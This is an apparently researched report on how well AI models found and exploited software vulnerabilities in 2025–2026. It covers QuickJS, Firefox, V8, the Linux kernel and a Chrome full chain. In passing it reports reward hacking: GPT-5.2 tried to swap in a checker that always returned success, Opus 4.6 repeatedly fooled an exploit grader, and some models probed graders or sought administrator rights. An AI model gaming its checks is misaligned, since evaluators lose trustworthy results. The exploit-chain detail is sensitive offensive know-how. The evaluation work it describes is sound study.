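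The attacker also needs a machine that runs ksmbd, and an ordinary Linux computer does not. The Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD* page tells administrators to build the server into the kernel or load it as a module, configure it, and then start a separate program that works with it. The traditional alternative is Samba, which runs outside the kernel. In slides from 2024, Jeon, who created and maintains ksmbd, said it was used in router software such as OpenWrt and in products such as network cameras and smart whiteboards. He also listed Ubuntu, Debian and openSUSE, but a distribution can include ksmbd without turning it on. These sources don't give the number of exposed machines, but they do show that ksmbd is not part of a default-configured target in the sense used here.

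The code is also fairly young. According to Phoronix's *KSMBD Declared Stable*, the developers dropped the "experimental" label with Linux 6.6, after two years of fixes and testing. Jeon's slides mention many vulnerability reports from outside researchers. Finding one more flaw in ksmbd is therefore an easier test than finding one in V8, which has had far more attention.

Two human-written exploits from the same year give some idea of the work that comes after discovery. In September, Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that a researcher had combined two older ksmbd flaws to run code in the kernel over the network, with standard mitigations on and no action by a user. The following month, Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) described a professional team's exploit for another flaw in the server. The team had run short of time and settled for local privilege escalation.

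Heelan's test did not measure whether o3 could have done the same, because o3 had no way to run the server and try an attack.

### Exploits for a smaller target, January 2026

Eight months later, Heelan tested exploitation directly, with newer models and proper tools. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that tried to exploit QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. An Opus 4.5 agent had found a previously unknown use-after-free in QuickJS, and Heelan gave the exploit-writing agents a report of the flaw and an input that triggered it. These agents therefore didn't have to find the flaw themselves, whereas finding one had been o3's whole task.

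According to *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical write-up, the agents had a debugger and other standard tools, but no advice on how to write exploits or get past particular defences. He normally ran each model ten times per task, with a limit of 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per run, or about $30 for Opus 4.5. The defences varied between tasks, and the exploit had to start a command shell in some tasks and write a file or connect to an outside server in others.

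Heelan tested whether each exploit did something that QuickJS could not normally do. Such a test is much harder to fake than a written report, though in one task he also used an AI model to judge whether the exploit met an extra condition. GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software for that check with a version that always returned success. Heelan caught this, which heise online's *AI and Security* counts among the reasons to take the study seriously.

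The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. Both models turned the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory, and they solved most tasks in under an hour. GPT-5.2 solved every task. Opus 4.5 solved all but two, but Heelan never ran it on one of those because it had struggled with similar tasks and he wanted to save resources. He says ten runs are too few to rank the models. On the three most elaborate tasks, he also stopped each model's runs as soon as one of its agents succeeded, so those tasks give no useful success rate.

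In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a file while address randomisation and several other mitigations were on. Heelan had removed QuickJS's built-in file functions, and a sandbox stopped the program from starting a shell. One agent succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running at the same time. Heelan had not seen the agent's approach written down anywhere, though he suspected that professional exploit developers already knew it.

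This is strong evidence that by early 2026 models could develop an exploit from a memory flaw with serious mitigations on. It is much weaker evidence about browsers. QuickJS has about 74,000 lines of code, and Heelan says the engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times larger and more complex. The agents got past the mitigations through known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, and found no general way to break them. The sandbox in the hardest task was also far weaker than Chrome's two sandboxes. It stopped the process from starting new programs but allowed it to write files, so GPT-5.2 could reach its goal without escaping.

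In May 2025, Heelan told expert researchers that o3 was not about to replace them and would make them more efficient. By January 2026, he expected that the number of tokens a group could afford, rather than the number of hackers it employed, would soon limit its ability to attack. He calls this industrialisation, and it requires an environment where an agent can search for a solution without human help, and a fast, accurate way to check the result. Exploit development offers both, because an attacker can install a copy of the target and fail as often as necessary. Heelan was less sure about moving through a victim's network, where one wrong action can expose the attacker and end the operation.

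The heise article argues that someone could now build zero-day exploits for almost all internet-connected devices for a manageable sum. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, claims that agents had made tedious mitigations useless and could turn crashes into full exploit chains. Heelan tested only one flaw in one small engine, so his experiment does not support either claim. He was "almost certain" that the same models could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras within a week, but he had not tried it.

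He was more cautious about hard targets. Because his agents had succeeded with QuickJS, he thought models would probably be able to exploit Chrome's and Firefox's JavaScript engines soon, if they could not already, but he said nobody could be sure without using the tokens to test it. He thought existing tests did not help much because they used old flaws, artificial programs or hacking puzzles. He asked AI companies to run their agents on the Linux kernel and Firefox, then publish how many billions of tokens they used and how many exploits they obtained, even if they obtained none.

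## Two Claude models and the same Firefox flaws, 2026

Heelan had asked AI companies to try their agents on Firefox and publish what they spent and how many exploits they obtained. Anthropic published figures of this kind in March 2026, after its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find new flaws in Firefox and then asked it to exploit them. In April they published results for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the same flaws. The work with Big Sleep and o3 had produced no exploits to count. Anthropic's results make it possible to measure how far Opus 4.6's ability to exploit flaws lagged behind its ability to find them, and how much of that lag remained in Mythos Preview.

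### Twenty-two flaws in two weeks

Anthropic began the project because it needed a harder test than CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model reproduces known flaws in open-source software. By late 2025 its models were close to solving the whole benchmark. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that they collected past Firefox flaws and found that Opus 4.6 could reproduce many of them. But the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so the team asked it to look for unknown ones in the current browser.

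Anthropic researchers started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which they could study separately from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free. Three researchers checked it before sending it to Mozilla with a fix that the model had written. By the time they submitted it, Opus 4.6 had found 50 more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not affect security.

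The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 source files and sent 112 reports. In two weeks of searching, they found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Mozilla's engineers could confirm the reports quickly because each came with a minimal test case, a small input that reproduces the bug. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, they began fixing the flaws within hours, and Firefox 148 contained fixes for all 22. Like Chrome's developers, they did not need exploits to rate the flaws. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says they rate flaws high based on crash symptoms, such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer, and assume that an attacker could exploit any such flaw with enough effort. The 14 high ratings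 are good evidence of dangerous memory errors, but Mozilla had not tested whether anyone could exploit them.

The other 90 reports described bugs that did not receive a CVE number. Some of the less serious findings were failed assertions of the kind that fuzzers also find, though Mozilla says the model found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning that every bug was real, though only about one report in five led to a CVE. In Heelan's smaller test, a similar share of o3's reports were correct, but the rest were false alarms.

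### Two exploits from about 350 attempts

For the exploit test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had reported to Mozilla. The model had to work out which flaws were useful, but it did not have to search for them. To succeed, its exploit had to read a secret file on the target machine and write a copy somewhere else, which JavaScript in that setting should not be able to do.

A separate program ran each exploit on a fresh copy of the target and checked for the copied file. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, say they had to strengthen this check several times because the model kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit. Heelan had caught GPT-5.2 trying something similar. An automatic check is evidence only if the model cannot fool it, so the researchers also took apart one successful exploit to confirm that it was real.

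The model produced two working exploits in about 350 attempts, with hints that directed it to different pieces of code. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total, so the success rate was about 0.6% and each working exploit cost roughly $2,000. Anthropic estimates that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, failed completely.

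The exploit the researchers analyzed used a type confusion, a flaw in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Opus 4.6 used the flaw to read and write memory, and then to execute code. The researchers suspect this flaw was easier to exploit than most, because the model did not have to arrange memory carefully or add a second exploit to get past other mitigations. They could not explain why the model succeeded with this flaw and failed with the others.

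The target was also much weaker than a real browser. It was a JavaScript shell, a program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, set up to resemble the process in which Firefox handles a web page. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, most importantly the process sandbox. It acknowledges that these defences would have been effective against either exploit in the real browser, so Opus 4.6 had built at most the first stage of a browser attack.

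### 181 exploits from 250 attempts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues report that it produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox flaws and achieved "register control" 29 more times. Registers are small storage slots that hold the values a processor is working on. An attacker who controls them can strongly influence what the program does next, but has not yet run their own code.

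Carlini and colleagues compare these 181 exploits with the two that Opus 4.6 produced in "several hundred" attempts. The comparison could be misleading because they do not say how many attempts Mythos Preview made. That number is in Anthropic's system card for the model, a document on its abilities and risks. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned the March experiment into a standard test. Each model received 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It made five attempts starting from each category, 250 in total, and could switch to a different crash if that looked more promising.

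Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the system card's charts, gives the same percentage for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6, or two successes in 250 attempts. Opus 4.6's rate is below 1% in both the original test and the standard one. The table shows these figures and those from a variant of the test. Where Anthropic's documents and the summary give only percentages, the counts are calculated from them, assuming 250 attempts.

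| Model and test | Attempts | Working exploits | Partial control only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, original test | About 350 | 2 (0.6%) | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, standard test | 250 | 2 (0.8%) | 36 (14.4%) |
| Mythos Preview, standard test | 250 | 181 (72.4%) | 29 (11.6%) |
| Mythos Preview, two flaws removed | 250 | 11 (4.4%) | 202 (80.8%) |

The difference between the models in the standard test is far too large to be luck. Memory of a published exploit is also an unlikely explanation, because the Firefox flaws had become public only weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues did notice that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit known kernel flaws, one of them from 2024. The main weakness of the evidence is that Anthropic ran and graded the exploit tests itself. Mozilla's independent confirmation covered the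 flaws but not the 181 exploits.

### The two flaws behind most of the successes

The 181 exploits used far fewer than 181 flaws. Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt used the same two, even when the model started from a different crash. When the researchers removed those two flaws and repeated the test, the share of attempts that ended in full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, another part of the unofficial summary. Across the tests, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 only one.

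The two percentages apply to different situations. An attacker with a collection of flaws needs only one that works, and will naturally choose the easiest. Mythos Preview was very good at this, picking the best candidates from the crashes and producing a working exploit nearly three times out of four. The 4.4% better indicates how the model would do once defenders had fixed the easiest flaws. Four is also a small number of flaws compared with 50 categories of crash, although Anthropic does not say how many distinct flaws those categories contained.

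Opus 4.6 reached partial control in 36 of its 250 attempts, so it made a fair amount of progress towards an exploit despite its near-zero success rate. With the two easiest flaws removed, Mythos Preview gained partial control in about four attempts out of five but rarely got any further. These results suggest that the main difficulty with the harder flaws was getting from controlling a crash to running code.

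Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had a combined rate of partial and full success that rose from 4.4% to 12.0% when the two flaws were removed. Anthropic read a few of its transcripts and suggests that Sonnet 4.6 recognised the same two flaws as the most promising but could not turn them into primitives. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly. If so, choosing the right flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model that has only the first can waste its attempts on flaws it cannot exploit.

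Another Anthropic test, on about a thousand open-source projects, provides some evidence that Mythos Preview's advantage did not depend on two Firefox flaws that were convenient to exploit. Mythos Preview took full control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never did.

In the Firefox test, neither model had to escape the process sandbox, so neither produced a full chain. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview built a browser exploit that did escape the browser's sandboxes, but that was in separate work and is not counted in the 181. An outside group also tested an early version of Mythos Preview on a different kind of sandbox, and the model found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the tests' token limits, so this result may understate what it could do.

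### 271 more flaws in Firefox 150

Mozilla, meanwhile, had continued the search itself. After fixing the first flaws Anthropic reported, its engineers built a harness on top of their fuzzing system. The harness has a model look for a flaw in a particular file, then write and run a test case, which filters out suspected flaws that nobody can reproduce. The engineers first used it with Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) says the work that followed Anthropic's reports found dozens more vulnerabilities.

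The engineers then switched to an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the 423 were found by outside reporters, other models and fuzzers.

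Mozilla credits its improved harness as well as the improved models, and the two searches differed in who ran them and how. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The increase from Opus 4.6's 22 flaws to the new model's 271 therefore doesn't show that the new model was twelve times better at finding them. The totals can also be confusing because Mozilla groups flaws it finds internally under shared CVE numbers. Firefox 150 had three such groups, which together covered 316 bugs from all of Mozilla's internal methods.

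One flaw Mozilla has described was a 20-year-old error in Firefox's code for XSLT, the language for transforming documents that Chrome handled with libxslt. Several others could have helped an attacker escape the process sandbox. When Mozilla looks for sandbox escapes, it assumes the attacker has already taken over the process that displays a page, and lets the model alter that process's code to imitate the takeover. The resulting test case shows only a possible second stage of an attack.

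Mozilla generally does not build exploits, and it has not published what share of the 271 flaws can be turned into them. Its developers saw in their logs that the model had repeatedly tried a method of escaping the sandbox that human researchers had used earlier. Those attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the whole method. The change was more useful than a series of individual fixes because it also blocked later attacks.

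The 271 flaws are very strong evidence that Mythos Preview can find vulnerabilities. Mozilla says it has found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. It also says it has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which is why it hopes defenders can eventually find every flaw.

### How long the gap lasted

Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, one of the most heavily tested browsers, but it could exploit only one flaw, and it did so unreliably and with the sandbox removed. Anyone who judged its ability to attack by the flaws it found would have greatly overestimated it. In March, Anthropic concluded that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. The company also warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

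The gap was much smaller when Anthropic published its next results a month later. The models may have been less than a month apart. Carlini and colleagues describe their April post as covering what they had found "over the past month", so Anthropic was probably testing Mythos Preview at about the time it published the Opus 4.6 result. They say they did not specifically train the model to write exploits, and attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, a developer could close the gap without intending to.

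General improvement does not always have this effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, puts that model substantially behind Mythos Preview on cybersecurity. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was better at identifying flaws but still substantially behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos on the Firefox 147 test, but that its full successes had risen only about halfway from Opus 4.8's level to Mythos's. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported that this model still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on the same test. The gap that narrowed within a month in Anthropic's strongest models was therefore still visible in the Opus line five months later.

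## Models handed known flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Anthropic ran and graded its Firefox tests itself, and two convenient flaws accounted for nearly all of the successes. In May 2026, university researchers published two benchmarks that allow a broader comparison. Both use flaws that developers have already fixed. The model is told where the flaw is and scored on how far it gets towards an exploit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says models already scored close to the maximum on many older security benchmarks, which made it hard to tell how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

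### Where models stopped on 41 V8 flaws

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8. For each flaw, the model received a short description, V8's source code, a debugger and the patch that fixed it. It received no proof of concept, so it had to work out from the patch how to trigger the flaw. The model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Each turn consisted of one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

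The benchmark's 16 capabilities form five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model has to make V8 run the faulty code. In the second, it has to trigger the flaw, for example with an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. The third tier consists of primitives that work inside the V8 sandbox, and the fourth of primitives that reach memory outside it. In the top tier, the model has to control which instruction runs next and then run code of its own choice. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage in at least one of its three attempts.

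| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the V8 sandbox | Primitive outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The other three models, Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, triggered between 5 and 16 flaws and built no primitives. All nine models could make V8 run the faulty code for at least 38 flaws, but this mostly tests whether a model can read a patch.

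The publicly available models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Lee and Brumley think these flaws are easier because the relevant code is in one place, whereas a flaw in V8's compiler requires a model to reason about several stages of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds.

Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (43.9%). It did so on 16 in a second version of the test, where the harness automatically prompted models to continue when they stopped early and to wrap up when they were running out of turns. Cheng and colleagues count every flaw the model exploited in either version, for a total of 21 (51.2%), so that figure reflects six attempts per flaw.

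For the typical flaw among the 18, two of the three attempts succeeded. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, or about $25,000 for the main test and $1,400 for each flaw exploited. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw of this kind, but the exploit has to work on the version Google is running at the time.

No other model reached code execution in Lee and Brumley's own harness. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when they ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, though Cheng and colleagues, citing the benchmark's public leaderboard, put the number at two. Bugcrowd, a security company that Brumley is affiliated with, says GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time, but the preprint contradicts this. Bugcrowd's claim may be based on the 20 to 22 flaws for which GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox when it had Codex or the extra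 prompts.

### Checks that a copied answer cannot pass

Heelan and Anthropic had both caught models trying to fool the program that graded their exploits. Lee and Brumley designed their checks with this in mind. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number there that the exploit must retrieve. The test runs three times with different memory layouts, and the exploit earns credit only if it succeeds every time. An exploit that contains a fixed address, copied from an earlier run or a published article, will fail when the layout changes. Models submitted 429 programs with fixed addresses in the main test, and none earned credit that way.

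The grader runs each exploit on copies of V8 that the model cannot alter. To earn credit for code execution, the exploit has to make the operating system do something that JavaScript cannot request. Some models looked for information about the grader or tried to obtain administrator rights, but they earned no credit for this.

Requiring three successes in a row also excludes exploits that work only by luck. For one flaw whose public exploits depended on chance, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

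Accounts differ on who ran the Claude models. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran them and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. According to the preprint, Lee and Brumley conducted all the experiments themselves. Either way, people outside Anthropic checked these exploits, which did not happen with the 181 in the Firefox test.

Lee and Brumley left the V8 sandbox and V8's other standard mitigations on, but they ran V8 in a standalone program instead of in Chrome, so there was no process sandbox to escape. Cheng and colleagues compare code execution in this test to control of one browser tab, so an attacker would still need to escape the process sandbox, the last of the three links in a typical Chrome exploit chain.

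### Models that give up too early

Many models stopped making progress on the V8 flaws before using all their turns. Lee and Brumley took this as a sign that the models lacked the necessary reasoning and that more turns would not have helped much. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) give a reason to doubt that interpretation in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*. They ran two newer models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with a limit of 2,000 turns. More than 90% of the runs ended because the model stopped on its own. Neither model reached code execution on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited.

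Kang and colleagues then changed the harness to keep the models working. When a model kept trying to stop, the harness restarted it from a summary of its work. In the summary, the model had to replace any claim that a capability was impossible with a statement that it had not found a way yet. With these changes, MiMo reached code execution on 5 of the 21 flaws and DeepSeek on 2. The average run cost $14.56 for MiMo and $2.82 for DeepSeek.

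The gains shrank as the runs went on, and Kang and colleagues chose flaws that they knew a model could exploit. Even so, their result means that a low score may reflect how a harness handles a model that has judged a flaw unexploitable. It also means that such a judgment is weak evidence about the flaw. In one experiment, MiMo achieved 13.7% of the capabilities that it had labeled impossible earlier in the same run.

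### 898 flaws with two hours for each

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection of 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary open-source programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The team includes researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although its academic members designed the benchmark. A model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt to read a secret that it could obtain only by running code with privileges it should not have.

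Mitigations such as address randomisation and the V8 sandbox are off in the standard setting. Wang and colleagues later turned them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The table shows the two best models' results as counts and as shares of all flaws in each group.

| Target | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs (520) | 107 (20.6%) | 25 (4.8%) | 71 (13.7%) | 10 (1.9%) |
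| V8 (185) | 38 (20.5%) | 17 (9.2%) | 27 (14.6%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 (6.2%) | 3 (1.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| All (898) | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) |

GPT-5.4 came third with 54 successes, and no other model had more than 15. The companies had lifted their usual safety filters for the test. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. The comparison between the top two models is slightly uneven because Mythos Preview received extra instructions.

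These percentages are shares of all 898 flaws, including any that can't be exploited. Many of the flaws came from fuzzers, and nobody knows how many can lead to code execution. Together, the models exploited 239 flaws, or 26.6%, including some that Mythos Preview solved only when it had six hours. It was still making progress when the six hours ended, while Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all of its successes within 30 minutes.

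Mythos Preview got past the V8 sandbox and ran code on 43.9% of the flaws in ExploitBench, but on 9.2% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym. The mix of flaws probably explains part of the difference. Lee and Brumley took ExploitBench's flaws from the V8 Exploit Tracker, which may favour flaws that people can exploit. They also allowed three attempts and supplied the patch. Neither percentage measures how often Mythos Preview can exploit V8 flaws in general.

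A crash report can also make a flaw look less dangerous than it is. One V8 flaw in ExploitGym crashed only a debug version of V8, through a failed assertion like the one that first revealed Big Sleep's SQLite flaw. The ordinary version just reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution with the mitigations off, but failed with them on.

### Mitigations and the kernel

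With the mitigations on, Mythos Preview could still exploit 45 (28.7%) of the 157 flaws it had exploited without them, and GPT-5.5 could still exploit 21 (17.5%) of its 120. GPT-5.4 could still exploit three, and the other models none. The true success rates over all 898 flaws may be a little higher than these counts imply, since each model was retested only on flaws it had already exploited. A model that failed one attempt without the mitigations could conceivably succeed in another with them.

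The models that got past these defences mostly used weaknesses that exploit writers already knew, as Heelan's agents had done with QuickJS. Mythos Preview's count of V8 exploits fell from 38 to 17 when the V8 sandbox and address randomisation were on, while GPT-5.5's fell from 27 to 3. This matches the large gap between the two models at the V8 sandbox boundary in ExploitBench.

The order was different for the kernel, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview 12, although with so few successes the difference could be luck. No other model exploited more than one. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced ability. All the programs on a machine use the same kernel memory, so its layout is hard to predict. Many kernel flaws depend on timing, an exploit may work on only one version of the kernel, and a crash gives the model little information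 about its cause.

Each model started from a restricted process inside a virtual machine and had to take control of the kernel. A success was therefore a complete local privilege escalation, so the kernel results are closer to a finished attack than the V8 results.

The kernel test's two defences are address randomisation and restrictions on user namespaces. User namespaces are a Linux feature that gives ordinary users some administrator-like powers in a closed-off area and exposes more of the kernel to them. With both defences on, GPT-5.5 kept 8 of its 22 exploits and Mythos Preview kept 3 of its 12. Some failures may not reflect the models' skill, because restricting user namespaces can make the faulty code unreachable.

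### Exploits for the wrong flaw

The 157 and 120 successes include only exploits for the flaw that Wang and colleagues assigned. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks (25.2%), using a different flaw in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 (23.4%), using a different flaw in 90. Mythos Preview leads clearly in exploits for the assigned flaw, but the two models are almost level when exploits for other flaws are included.

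Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In rarer cases, it decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and searched the program for others, sometimes with a fuzzer. The benchmark was supposed to leave out the discovery of flaws, but these models found and used other flaws when that was the easier way to get the secret.

A developer who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is needs the lower count. There is an argument for the higher count too, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. But the benchmark uses old versions of programs, which contain other flaws that developers have since fixed and that a model may remember, so the higher count overstates what the same model could do to a current version. The same problem arose with the root exploits in OpenAI's kernel run of October 2026.

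Wang and colleagues had AI judges decide which flaw each exploit used, and compared the judges' decisions with those of human experts on 58 exploits, 28 of which used an unrelated flaw. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. A judge based on Opus 4.6 was wrong twice, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Only the Opus 4.6 judge assessed Mythos Preview's exploits. If it made the same share of errors there, about five of the 157 successes used an unrelated flaw and belong with the other 69. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but the correction is small.

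ExploitBench has no such judge, and its checks for the higher tiers measure only what an exploit can do. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so it presumably received full credit for that task.

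### Higher scores and remembered flaws

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5. On ExploitGym, the three models scored 42.4%, 30.3% and 22.0% respectively. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that a specialised OpenAI model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June.

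These figures are not directly comparable with the ones from May. Astra's ExploitBench score combines the capabilities from five attempts per flaw, according to Socket. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, without the extra prompts, averaged 9.55 of 16 capabilities, or about 60%, with each attempt counted separately. Even so, a perfect score requires code execution on all 41 flaws if OpenAI kept Lee and Brumley's scoring rules. The benchmark was less than four months old when Astra reached that score.

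Astra was much less successful on other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluated the model with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38.1%). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI suspected that Astra's ExploitBench score was too high because the model might have seen the old flaws in training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra reached code execution at a rate of 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. These must be shares of attempts, not flaws, since 39% of 20 is not a whole number.

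GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 78.5% and 5.5% measure different things, so the fall from one to the other is not strong evidence of memorisation. The ExploitBench score includes credit for partial progress, whereas only code execution counts towards the 5.5%. The newer flaws are also in newer versions of V8, which may be better defended.

Mythos Preview exploited a larger share of the older flaws than of the newer ones, and the same two explanations fit this pattern. Kang and colleagues list the flaws it exploited in at least one version of ExploitBench. Judging by the years in the CVE numbers, it exploited 14 of the 19 flaws from 2023 and 2024 but only 4 of the 16 from 2025 and 2026. (The other six are listed without CVE numbers.) A difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The model may have learned more about the older flaws in training. But Lee and Brumley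 test each flaw in the version of V8 from just before its fix, so the older flaws also come with an older, less finished V8 sandbox.

In December 2026, Anthropic directly tested whether models remembered 21 disclosed flaws in four open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. These were logic flaws, in which a program breaks one of its own rules. Researchers asked models about each flaw without showing them the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 flaws disclosed through 2024, and at most 1 of the 11 disclosed afterwards. The older Opus 4.5 recalled none.

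Memory did not account for all of the improvement in finding these flaws. There were 21 flaws, nine of which no model recalled. Mythos 5.2 still found five of those nine from the source code, while Opus 4.5 found one. However, Anthropic tested only whether models could find flaws. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model already has a description of the flaw, so the most useful thing it could remember is a published exploit.

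Lee and Brumley's checks only partly protect against memorisation. Exploits that reuse copied addresses fail, but a model could take the method of a published exploit from its training data and write a version that calculates the addresses afresh. Lee and Brumley saw models use general techniques apparently learned in training, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Many of ExploitGym's kernel flaws come from a Google competition whose entries include complete exploits and explanations. The AI judges were supposed to reject copies of public exploits, but they may miss those that a model has adapted from its training data.

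Some of the exploits cannot have come from memory. The V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited, starting from a debug-only crash, postdates the model's training data. In OpenAI's test on recent flaws, Astra also found two unreported V8 vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain.

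## XBOW's three-flaw attack on Chrome, August 2026

In August 2026 the security company XBOW used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to combine three previously unknown Chrome flaws into an attack chain that got from a web page to the rest of the machine. Neither benchmark required a model to do this. Dolan-Gavitt, the XBOW researcher who built the chain with the agents, says the work took six days, from 2 to 7 August, and cost roughly $40,000 in model charges. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, the first full-chain reward under rules Google had introduced in April.

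In XBOW's demonstration, a web page opens the Windows Calculator, which security researchers often use as harmless proof that they can run a program of their choice. The victim only has to load the page, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). A real attacker could use the same access to install spyware or steal files.

### From the page to the machine

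Chrome confines a web page with the V8 sandbox and the process sandbox, and XBOW's chain escaped both. It used one flaw in V8 and one to escape each sandbox, the same three-part structure that the OffensiveCon slides had shown two years earlier.

| Where the flaw was | What it gave the attacker | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Maglev, one of V8's compilers | Read and write access throughout the memory inside the V8 sandbox | None yet |
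| The decoding of animated WebP images | One write to a chosen place outside that memory | V8 sandbox |
| Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler | Code execution outside the renderer's restrictions | Process sandbox |

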